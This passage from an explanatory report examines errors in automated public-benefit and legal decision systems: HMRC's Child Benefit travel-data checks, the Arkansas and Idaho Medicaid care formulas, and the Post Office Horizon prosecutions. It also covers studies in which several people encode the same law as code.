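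Fast and CSG argued that they had not caused the plaintiffs' injuries and, as private companies, could not be sued for violating constitutional rights. The district court rejected both arguments and let the claims against the companies continue. The two officials still in the case, Moffet-Massey and Stephen Geskey, who had headed the agency's policy unit, also failed to get the claims against them dismissed at that stage. Geskey testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that his superiors had ignored him.

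The two officials won on appeal in June 2023. American officials are personally liable for this kind of violation only if the law was already clear when they acted. In 2019 the appeals court had held that the plaintiffs' due process rights were clearly established, given what they had alleged. After reviewing the evidence, the court concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown that the agency's procedures violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). One of the three judges partly dissented, according to the opening of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The ruling did not decide whether the contractors were liable.

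Another group of claimants, led by Grant Bauserman, sued the agency in state court in September 2015. The state argued that they had missed a six-month deadline for suing, but the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. In July 2022 the same court held that people whose rights under the state constitution are violated by state officers can, in most circumstances, sue the state for damages. The ACLU of Michigan, which had filed a brief supporting that outcome, describes the decision in *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. Claimants who sue the state this way do not have to show that a particular supervisor should have known better.

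### A departure with no return

Child Benefit in the United Kingdom goes to about 6.9 million families. Broadly, a claimant must be responsible for a child, be "present and ordinarily resident" in the country, and have a right to live there. Exceptions include government employees posted abroad and some people who move to European countries. After the first claim, a family may have no further contact with HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, until the child is 16. Some parents emigrate and never tell HMRC.

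HMRC decided to use the Home Office's travel data to look for Child Benefit claimants who were living abroad. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, the Home Office compared a list of claimants with airline passenger records and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The check thus treated a recorded departure with no recorded return in the following 12 weeks as a sign of living abroad.

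The records could lack a return for several innocent reasons. Airlines send passenger details before travel, so the data include people who booked and never boarded. Border control data on people leaving might have corrected this, but Britain does not currently collect them. The matching used only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared not to have returned. People in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive across a land border with no passenger records. The Home Office had warned HMRC not to determine residence from these data alone.

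The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and business travellers who changed their plans without cancelling the outward flight. Simon Pilbrow, from Staines-upon-Thames, did travel, taking his family to Vienna for five days in 2023. He flew from and back to Heathrow, but HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return (The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*).

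### The pilot worked better than the rollout

HMRC tried the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll records and dropped people who still had a job in Britain, which removed 527 of the 4,183 matches HMRC investigated. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 2,245 of them (61 per cent) ineligible.

The two error measures also give very different results for the pilot. HMRC eventually cleared 1,938 of the matched claimants, counting those removed by the payroll check. If everyone HMRC did not find ineligible was eligible, the travel data wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of eligible claimants. Yet 46 per cent of the matches were wrong, because so few claimants had emigrated. Before the full rollout, HMRC judged that fewer than 1 per cent of Child Benefit recipients would be eligible people subject to an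 enquiry, and that proving their entitlement would be a small burden.

HMRC then changed the procedure it had tested in the pilot. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. At a workshop in May 2025, it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A 12-month search would not have included Pilbrow's 2023 holiday.

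Nobody senior was responsible for the decision as a whole. The government board that approves such data sharing had recommended a wider rollout based on the pilot, and HMRC did not tell the board that the procedure would differ from the pilot's. The board's rules did not require HMRC to report changes after a pilot, although the board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major ones.

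Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. It stopped each family's payments immediately and gave them a month to prove they lived in Britain. Anyone who did not reply would lose the benefit. HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated these decisions, because staff suspended each payment and assessed the evidence. As in Michigan, staff made the decisions, but the procedure had removed the evidence that might have changed them.

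The standard letter asked for journey tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a medical summary. People whose records showed travel to a country in the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with 73 questions and a request for items such as payslips and birth certificates. A ticket showing the date of return is reasonable proof for someone who has been away and come back, but someone who never boarded the plane has no such ticket and must prove that a trip in the government's records did not happen.

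### How many families were wrongly cut off

Journalists at The Detail and the Guardian exposed the suspensions in late October, when calls from claimants were already rising sharply. HMRC stopped opening enquiries, apologised, brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm their residence by phone. By mid-November it had restored payments to 5,327 families through the payroll check alone. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, called dropping the earlier checks a "costly error" (BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*).

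The official count of mistakes changed repeatedly. HMRC first acknowledged 3,673 cases, as of 31 October. In January 2026 it reported about 17,000, and it later found errors in its own records. The latest count is in a letter to the committee from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). By 27 July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases, confirming about 14,400 families as eligible and finding about 9,300 ineligible. If each suspension counts as a report of a breach, 61 per cent of the reports in the closed cases were wrong. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families were eligible, so 90 per cent of the reports there were wrong.

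Both totals are uncertain. HMRC let many people clear themselves by phone without documents, and the National Audit Office thought this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 14,400 may live abroad. The 9,300 is more doubtful. In January 2026, about 5,600 cases remained open because the claimants had not answered letters or calls, and HMRC deemed them to have left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

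In Marks's monthly table, open cases fell from 5,700 to 500 between the January and February counts, and the ineligible total rose from 5,000 to 9,600. So up to half of the final ineligible group seem to be people whose only recorded evidence of emigration is a missing flight record and a missing reply. Many of them probably have emigrated, since someone living in Britain would notice the lost money and have a strong reason to call. That makes silence better evidence here than in Michigan, where the questionnaire often went to people who no longer received benefits. But silence doesn't confirm emigration, and the ineligible total fell by about 300 between March and July as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent evidence.

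The same uncertainty affects the pilot, in which HMRC also ended payments to people who did not respond. HMRC took the pilot's 61 per cent ineligibility rate as support for suspending payments immediately, but some of the people counted as ineligible may never have seen the letter.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, so neither it nor the auditors want to abandon the method. It repaid the missed benefit to the families it cleared, and by April 2026 it had also paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

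### The revised procedure

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It again checks payroll records before writing to anyone, and its travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland and cases in which the child was born after the supposed absence. A family has a month to reply before payments stop, and a second month before HMRC ends the claim. HMRC now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and claimants can submit them online.

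A resident who misses the first letter will now notice the missing money while there is still time to reply, so an unanswered second letter is stronger evidence that someone has left the UK than an unanswered first one. But HMRC still ends the claim after two months without a reply, and can then calculate a debt for the period when it thinks the person was abroad. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates, so if HMRC wrongly recorded a two-year absence, the debt would be almost £4,700. The self-employed and parents without a job remain more exposed to gaps in the travel data because payroll records do not protect them.

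By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those ineligible. It is too early to compare this favourably with the first rollout's 39 per cent, as Marks does, because the first rollout's rate rose from 8 per cent in December to 41 per cent in February as HMRC left the cases of people who had not replied until last. HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it had forecast. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to search a longer period of travel history again, this time excluding absences that ended before the family's claim began.

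## Findings people could not examine: Medicaid home care and the Post Office's Horizon system

HMRC at least gave Simon Pilbrow a reason for stopping his Child Benefit, and he could answer it with a ticket or a bank statement. To contest a machine's finding, a person needs to know the reason for it, be able to test that reason, and appeal to someone who can change the result. Disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho lacked most of this when formulas cut their home care, as did managers of British post offices when an accounting system called Horizon reported money missing.

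The American states did not use the two formulas to accuse anyone of breaking a rule, but they acted on each result unless the person affected could show it was wrong, much as Centrelink did with its averages.

### Arkansas: 23 groups in place of a nurse's judgment

Medicaid is the joint federal and state program that pays for health care for people on low incomes. Arkansas uses it to pay aides who help elderly and disabled people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person, asked questions and decided how many hours of help to allow. From January 2016, a nurse still asked the questions, but a formula called Resource Utilization Groups set the hours.

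Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers challenged the cuts, describes the procedure in *ARChoices*, its guide to the programme. The nurse asked more than 280 questions and scored many of the answers, for instance from 0 for someone who eats independently to 6 for someone who depends totally on others. The algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

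Brant Fries, a professor at the University of Michigan, developed the method with a network of researchers called interRAI. It estimates how much care one group needs relative to another, and each state then chooses the actual hours. Arkansas admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set its hours, so nobody could check why a particular group got 35 hours a week and not 46.

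The state's own review in May 2016 found that the change had cut hours for 47 per cent of recipients, or about 4,000 people. It produced no figures on the size of the cuts. Most of the hundred or so people who went to Legal Aid had lost 20 to 60 per cent of their hours, but people with large cuts are more likely to look for a lawyer.

Officials defended the formula by saying that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, and that the formula raised many people's hours as well as lowering others'. Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of favouritism. Fries has argued that a tested formula shares out a limited budget more fairly, and that people don't need to understand it any more than they need to understand a washing machine. The comparison doesn't hold when the formula is wrong, because the owner of a washing machine can see that the clothes are still dirty, whereas a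 recipient who gets 35 hours has nothing to compare the figure with.

### How the coding errors came out

In May 2016 Legal Aid sued the department in federal court on behalf of two recipients. The judge dismissed Bradley Ledgerwood's claim because he lacked standing to sue then. The other recipient, Ethel Jacobs, was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. The department had cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35.

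At the trial in October, a lawyer for Jacobs asked Fries, who had invented the formula, to work out her group himself from her assessment. This tested whether the software had encoded the formula correctly, and his answer differed from the computer's. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that the department's software had put her in a less severe category than it should have. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that there had been a mistake and that the department would restore her hours.

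The department's software contractor caused the fault by using a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had reduced the hours of about 19 per cent of recipients. He did not accept that it was an error, because New York used the same version and he considered the choice between the two marginal. The contractor's president said that, as far as the company knew, it had done the work correctly.

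The program's handling of cerebral palsy was more clearly a mistake. The contractor had not coded the condition properly, so the program miscalculated care hours for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few. The company accepted that this was its error.

Recipients could hardly have found either fault themselves. Someone with cerebral palsy could check that the nurse had recorded the diagnosis, and she probably had, but the error occurred later, inside the program. The nurses did not know how the formula worked. The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them with Legal Aid's help and on procedural grounds. The low success rate does not show that most of the calculations were right, because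 appellants who did not know about the coding errors could not have raised them. People who lost their appeals also owed the department for any extra care they had received while the appeal was pending.

Officials discussed the cerebral palsy error in internal emails. Some suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. Eventually one wrote that compensating them seemed the right thing to do.

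Correcting one person's group took a lot of work. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas awarded Legal Aid $75,780 in legal fees for 378.9 hours, half of what it had asked for, and about $8,000 for depositions.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

The federal judge, D. P. Marshall Jr., ruled for Jacobs on her claim about the department's notices. He ordered the department not to cut her hours unless it explained the specific reasons in writing, and it promised to correct its notices for everyone. He rejected her other main claim, which he later called the core of the case, that the department had no "ascertainable standards", meaning rules clear enough for people to tell what they have to show. He gave his reasons from the bench, and they are not in the written judgment, US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas'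 *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). A formula is in one sense a very exact standard, even if nobody who receives the letter can apply it.

The department then started listing which answers had changed since the last assessment and went back to using the formula. A recipient could learn from the new letters that her score for eating had fallen from five to four, but not that the program mishandled cerebral palsy.

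Ledgerwood and six others brought a second case in state court in January 2017, over the department's notice to the public. Arkansas law requires an agency to announce what a proposed rule would change, and the department's announcement in late 2015 had not mentioned the new way of setting hours. The seven said the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The consequences listed in a summary by the legal database Midpage included going without food and remaining in soiled clothing. The trial judge temporarily barred the department from cutting their hours. The state Supreme Court upheld the order in November 2017 and held that the seven did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing.

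In May 2018 the trial judge gave final judgment for the recipients and barred the department from using the formula for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The department soon brought back the same method through an emergency rule. It had some reason to hurry, because a federal Medicaid official had written in an email, reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that the state could not go back to nurses' discretion. The trial judge blocked the rule and held the department in contempt. In April 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the state Supreme Court reversed him and held that the department had validly adopted the emergency rule. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department had offered no evidence to justify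 the emergency and seemed to have circumvented the trial judge's order.

Neither case led to a ruling on whether the formula gave people the right number of hours. The recipients won both times because the department had not given proper notice, which it could fix by giving better notice of the same formula. The department later moved to a different assessment system, but in 2023 it agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another lawsuit over cuts in the programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

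### Idaho: a secret formula built from bad records

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities who live outside institutions an annual budget for their care. An assessor fills in a form about the person's needs, and a spreadsheet starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman it calls K.C. Her budget started at $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the budget to $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other answers.

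In July 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare changed the starting sum in its budget formula, the questions that counted and the amount attached to each. Many budgets fell, by as much as 42 per cent according to the complaint, which Courthouse News published. Letters to recipients gave only the new total. When recipients asked how the department had calculated it, they were told the method was a trade secret. Within weeks of the lawsuit, a judge ordered the department to disclose the formula, a lawyer in the case later told the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation whose Idaho branch represented the recipients.

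Disclosure showed how the department had built the formula. It started with 3,512 records of past participants and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had ID numbers that matched nobody in the department's systems, incomplete payment records or impossible values, including one person with a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733. That is 21 per cent of the original set. (The court says 66 per cent went unused, which fits only the records left after the first discard.)

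The department argued that the remaining 733 records were enough for statistical significance. That might be true of a random sample from a programme of about 3,600 people, but the records were not lost at random, because a change in record-keeping had left one region of the state underrepresented. The judge, B. Lynn Winmill, also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found.

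The department's staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little money for their needs, which would be several hundred people. The department had never checked the actual number. It also abolished a procedure in which an official reconsidered a participant's budget, although 62 per cent of these reconsiderations had ended in an increase. As with the Dutch objections, this rate is weak evidence about everyone else's budgets, but it was a reason to keep the procedure.

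The remaining ways to challenge a budget were hard to use. A programme manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no regulation defined, and did not have to give reasons for refusing. The participant could then appeal to a hearing officer, who could send the case back but could not change the budget. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian. One service coordinator who had helped with appeals said that none of her clients could have managed one alone.

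Participants also could not use the main evidence, a booklet of about 20 pages in which assessors scored their abilities. Assessors copied the totals onto worksheets by hand, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at the questions and scores but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to make the department produce the booklet. The publisher had objected that copying would damage its sales and let people prepare their answers.

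Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated due process. The parties' experts disagreed about how to repair it, so he told the department to draw up a plan with the recipients' lawyers and to test the formula regularly. He also required written standards for "health and safety", and a competent person to help each recipient before the department confirmed a cut. He thought a protective order, which limits who may see a document and what they may do with it, would meet most of the publisher's concerns about the booklet. Participants would see the pages they needed and the rest could stay confidential. This compromise may also be useful in treaty inspection, where much of the evidence would be confidential.

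Idaho later replaced the tool and tried to keep the new procedures secret as well. A federal judge refused to allow this, according to ACLU of Idaho (2023).

When people can see how a state applies its formula, they may find mistakes without a lawsuit. In September 2026 two parents in Nebraska, which also uses an interRAI tool, told a state committee that officials had made several typing errors when copying the chart that determines funding. They calculated that the errors could give one person nearly $68,000 too much and another the same amount too little (Bamer, 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*). The state has not confirmed the errors. It promised to look into them but declined to stop reducing people's funding in the meantime.

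### Horizon: when a shortfall became a debt

Horizon was an accounting system that the computer company Fujitsu ran for the Post Office from about 1999. It did not encode a law, and its case is more about proof than encoding. Independent contractors called subpostmasters managed most branches. Horizon recorded each sale, deposit and payment, and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, the system showed a shortfall.

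A shortfall can mean that somebody stole money or gave the wrong change, or that the calculated figure is wrong. In 2015 Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash delivery to a Scottish branch four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short although nothing was missing.

At the end of each accounting period, a manager had to declare that the accounts balanced before the branch could continue trading. Horizon let managers pay a shortfall at once or accept it as a debt to settle later, but gave them no option to dispute the figure. They could telephone a helpline, but they still had to accept the shortfall on the screen. The Post Office could later use this acceptance against them, much as Australians' online confirmations of their annual earnings could be used against them.

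The standard contract made a manager responsible for losses caused by the manager's "own negligence, carelessness or error", and for all losses caused by assistants. In letters demanding money, the Post Office told managers that they had to cover any loss. In the civil case that Alan Bates and 554 others brought, it took a somewhat narrower position but still argued that managers had to show they were not at fault. Mr Justice Fraser rejected this argument in March 2019, in the first main judgment in *Bates v Post Office*. He held that the Post Office had to prove that it had really lost money and that the manager's carelessness or error had caused the loss. He also held that it had a duty to investigate fairly before demanding payment, and he criticised it for misstating the contract in its letters.

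Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, had rung the helpline dozens of times about unexplained shortfalls. In 2007 he lost a case in which the judge decided that, because he had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's internal records. The court ordered him to pay about £26,000 and legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

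### The presumption that a computer works

The Post Office also prosecuted about 700 people itself, typically for theft or false accounting. As in any English criminal case, it had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But English courts presume that a machine, including a computer, was working properly unless there is some evidence that it was not. The accused only has to point to enough evidence of a fault to raise the question, and then the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

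The evidence of faults in Horizon was in Fujitsu's records. To get them, a defendant had to persuade a court that they were relevant, which was difficult without already knowing of a fault.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon data and fault records but received only some of them, and the court refused their request to stop the trial. Shortly before it began, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that produced discrepancies in the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

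In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of bugs and failed to disclose them. The Post Office stopped relying on him, but the people already convicted did not learn of this advice until appeals in 2020.

Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office called irrelevant and resisted disclosing in the *Bates* litigation. Once the claimants' expert had access to the log and the related fault reports, he could trace bugs to particular branches. Fraser's second main judgment, in December 2019, held that bugs had caused false shortfalls, that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the manager's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office settled the case that month for £57.75 million.

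The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had treated shortfalls shown by an unreliable system as definite losses and had in effect required defendants to prove that there was no loss, while withholding the material they needed to prove it. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute without examining each one. The number of quashed convictions, like the Robodebt refunds, does not show how many accusations were false.

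### Whether to keep the presumption

Under a 1984 Act, a party who wanted to use a computer record in an English criminal trial once had to show that the computer had been working properly, usually with a certificate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It argued that most computer errors are either obvious or come from wrong data entry, and that people who received a printout from someone else's network could not certify that the network was working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, as the Post Office was installing Horizon.

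The claim that computer errors are obvious looks weak today, because a program can handle millions of transactions correctly and fail only when, for example, a clerk presses a key twice on a slow connection. The practical argument is stronger. Criminal courts constantly rely on phone records, bank statements and emails, and few defendants seriously dispute them. If prosecutors had to prove that every system was reliable, a defendant with no real doubt about the evidence could still cause long delays by demanding proof.

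From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry proposed to focus on software-generated evidence and leave out material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. The presumption was still in force at the end of 2025.

Keeping the certificate requirement would probably not have saved most of the managers. Fujitsu employees routinely signed statements for the prosecution that the system had been operating properly, in much the same words as the old certificates. A court that demanded a certificate would have received one. Access to the fault records would have helped the managers more, and a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed something like this in 2021. Under their scheme, a party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the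 system's known errors, security standards and audits. That party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if these disclosures raised doubts.

Such disclosure would take little effort in routine cases, because a well-run system should already have the records. But an error log lists only the faults someone has noticed. Before the trial in Arkansas, the contractor could have handed over a complete list of known faults without mentioning diabetes, because it believed it was using the right version of the formula. The mistake was found only when someone who knew the formula worked through Ethel Jacobs's answers by hand.

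## Experiments in which several people encode the same law

The contractor that left diabetes out of Arkansas's care formula believed it had done the work correctly. Many of the other failures described so far came from agencies that chased savings or ignored legal advice, but careful people may also turn the same rule into different programs. Researchers have tested this by giving one law to several people, who had no budget target to meet and nothing to hide, and comparing the programs they wrote.

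### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti chose the speed limit, which is about as clear as a law can be. Speeding is a strict liability offence, so a driver who goes too fast is guilty whatever she knew or intended. A program that enforces the limit only has to compare the car's speed with it. The program does not have to judge anyone's state of mind, as Michigan's software did, or guess at missing dates, as Robodebt's did.

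The researchers took the speeds that a Toyota Prius's on-board computer recorded on an hour-long commute and prepared a realistic set of speed limits to go with them. They gave both to 52 programmers, all third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Each worked separately and had two weeks to write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets.

The groups of programmers received different instructions. The first had to implement "the letter of the law", according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and the researchers also explained it aloud. Programmers without such a specification could instead aim for what Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) calls the intent of the law, which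 meant tolerating minor infractions.

*Strict-ish liability?*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post about the experiment, reports that for the same drive, the students' programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Some students, especially those who had followed the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

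Much of the difference came from how the programmers counted offences. A car's computer takes speed readings continuously, so a programmer has to decide whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or a whole run of them is one. An officer with a speed gun cannot follow a car this closely, so the question seldom comes up.

Suppose the limit is 50 mph and the car records its speed once a second for ten seconds:

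48, 51, 53, 52, 50, 51, 49, 56, 57, 50.

| What the programmer counts as an offence | Offences | Total fine at $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 6 | $600 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 | 3 | $300 |
| Each run above 50, ignoring dips that last one reading | 1 | $100 |
| Each reading more than 5 mph over the limit | 2 | $200 |
| Each reading more than 10 mph over the limit | 0 | $0 |

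All five programs use the right speeds and the right limit. If a programmer counts readings, the result also depends on how often the car records its speed. A car that recorded ten readings a second would show about 60 offences in the same ten seconds. One that recorded every other second would show two or four, depending on whether it recorded the odd or even seconds.

Counting each run as one offence is more sensible, but it records one offence for a driver who holds a steady 57 mph for an hour and dozens for a driver who drifts between 49 and 51.

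Programmers also had to decide how far over the limit a driver could go before the program issued a ticket. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly to it. Police officers usually allow 5 to 10 mph, so a programmer must either add an allowance that isn't in the law or enforce the limit more strictly than police usually do. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who said yes if she could build in an exception for herself.

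Checking a program's result against a judge's is little help here, because two careful judges could count the offences in those ten seconds differently. Robodebt misapplied a rule that had a definite answer, whereas under this rule somebody has to decide how to count.

The researchers wanted someone with rule-making authority to do this and warned against leaving it to outside contractors. They also suggested a body to set standards for automated enforcement. Harry Surden, who moderated the discussion of the paper, pointed out that such unofficial choices are already common. Commercial tax software contains many judgments about what the tax code means, and the American tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

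The experiment used one commute and student programmers with no legal training. A traffic authority would probably notice a program that issued a ticket for every reading, but it would be less likely to notice one that counted a single stretch of speeding as three offences.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Most statutes are much longer than a speed limit, and encoding them is slow. The preprint *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) gives an anecdotal estimate that a proficient coder gets through four or five pages of legal text a day. Teams therefore divide an Act among their members, whose parts have to fit together. If one coder records a fact, such as a work's first appearance in Australia, under one name and a colleague's rule refers to it by another, the rule will never apply.

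In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues measured how closely different people's encodings of the same law match. They hired three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 over two weeks in late 2020. In the first week, each assistant encoded four sections on fair dealing, which let people use copyright material without permission for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. The assistants had up to seven and a half hours and could not communicate with one another. In the second week, they encoded three other sections, on what copyright is and how people infringe it. They first met for two hours to agree on key terms, then worked alone again.

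A coder first defines terms, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "copyright subsists in the work". The coder then joins the terms into if-then rules and ranks the rules that conflict. Suppose one rule forbids people to copy a book unless they own the copyright, and another permits fair dealing for research. Both apply to a student who photocopies a chapter for an essay. In the logic that Witt and colleagues used, the program reaches no conclusion about the student until the coder ranks one rule above the other. If the coder puts the first rule above the second, the program forbids copying that the Act allows.

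The researchers measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of terms the coders shared by the average number they wrote. If one coder wrote 40 terms and another 60, and 10 were the same, the similarity would be 10 divided by 50, or 20 per cent. The researchers compared rules in the same way, first as written and then after removing differences in capital letters, verb tenses and words like "the".

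| Average similarity between pairs of coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on key terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules after tidying | 17% | 39% |

Much of the disagreement over terms in the first week was only about spelling and wording. The study's design partly explains the improvement after the meeting, since the participants drafted terms together and then used them. The participants also encoded different sections each week, so the researchers cannot compare the two weeks directly. The researchers caution that three participants are too few to generalise from.

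The scores for rules probably overstate the legal disagreement. If one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two, the measure counts them as different although they have the same effect. The participants also differed in how finely they divided the text. For the four fair dealing sections, one wrote 47 terms and another 106.

The score can also be too high. Two coders who make the same mistake in the same words get 100 per cent, because the measure compares their encodings only with each other. Witt and colleagues therefore separate technical checking, which tests whether the code is well formed and consistent, from what they call legal alignment, which is whether the code matches the meaning a court would give the law's words. Australian courts consider a provision's context and purpose as well as its grammar, so a literal encoding can be wrong even when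 all the coders agree on it.

One of their examples shows why both checks matter. For the exception that covers research or study, one participant wrote a single term for that purpose, while another wrote eight, covering works produced for a course of study, works produced by a person lecturing in the course, and similar cases. Witt and colleagues suggest reconciling the two versions with a rule under which any of the eight terms establishes the purpose of research or study.

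This rule looks wrong because the eight terms describe how somebody produced the work, but the exception depends on why somebody else is using it. Under the rule, a company that copied a professor's lecture notes to sell them would count as having the purpose of research or study, though it would still have to show that its dealing was fair. Witt and colleagues use the rule to illustrate technical checking, before any legal review, and they warn that restructuring a rule to fit coding conventions can accidentally change its meaning.

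Some questions, such as those that depend on uncertain facts, cannot be settled in advance. The participants marked terms that needed human interpretation with an asterisk, so that later users of the code would know a person had to decide. Michigan's fraud program had no such marker for intent.

### A stricter method, and how it can repeat a mistake

The 2025 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, describes an attempt to improve on these results. Two groups of four people used a fixed method to encode the same sections of the Copyright Act, plus one more. They first named the terms according to five sentence patterns, then identified what each provision required, forbade or permitted, and finally wrote the if-then rules and translated them into the formal logic.

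The patterns address the problem of naming. Coders can turn the sentence "the first publication of the work took place in Australia" into a term about the publication or a term about the work, and without guidance they will choose differently. The researchers report significantly better agreement than in the experiment by Witt and colleagues, but different people took part, so some of the gain could come from the participants rather than the method.

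A shared method can also lead coders to make the same error. The Act says that copyright is a list of exclusive rights "unless the contrary intention appears". The researchers' worked example encodes this as a rule that copyright does not subsist in a work if a contrary intention appears. The more natural reading is that the definition does not apply where another provision uses "copyright" in a different sense, and the work stays protected. Eight coders who followed the example would agree perfectly on an incorrect rule.

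### Adding a lawyer to the team

To avoid mistranslating law into code, legal scholars often recommend automating only clear laws, but the speed limit was a clear law. They also often recommend having lawyers and programmers work together, which Witt and colleagues support too.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code that contained both precise and vague parts. Each team had to build a tool to ask ordinary users about their circumstances and tell them how the law applied. Five teams had a single computer scientist, four had two, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, conversations and messages, along with snapshots of the code.

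Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, including those built with a legal expert's help. They also tended to overstate how strict the law is. The participants did not notice the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were more confident in their tools than the results justified.

The computer scientists tended to treat the statute as a closed set of rules, while the law students read it differently. The teams had no way to reconcile the two approaches. Policy staff and lawyers in Australia's employment department had similarly misunderstood each other. A lawyer on the team can correct a misreading only if the programmer explains what the code does and the lawyer recognises that it matters.

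It is unclear why the mistakes were mostly too harsh. One possible explanation is that a program needs definite conditions, and the simplest way to make a vague standard definite is to require more than a court would. Dutch officials did something similar without software when they filled a gap in the Childcare Act with the all-or-nothing rule. Harsh errors of this kind are hard to detect. A driver who receives six tickets for ten seconds of driving will complain, but a person in debt who reads on a website that the law cannot help may give up.

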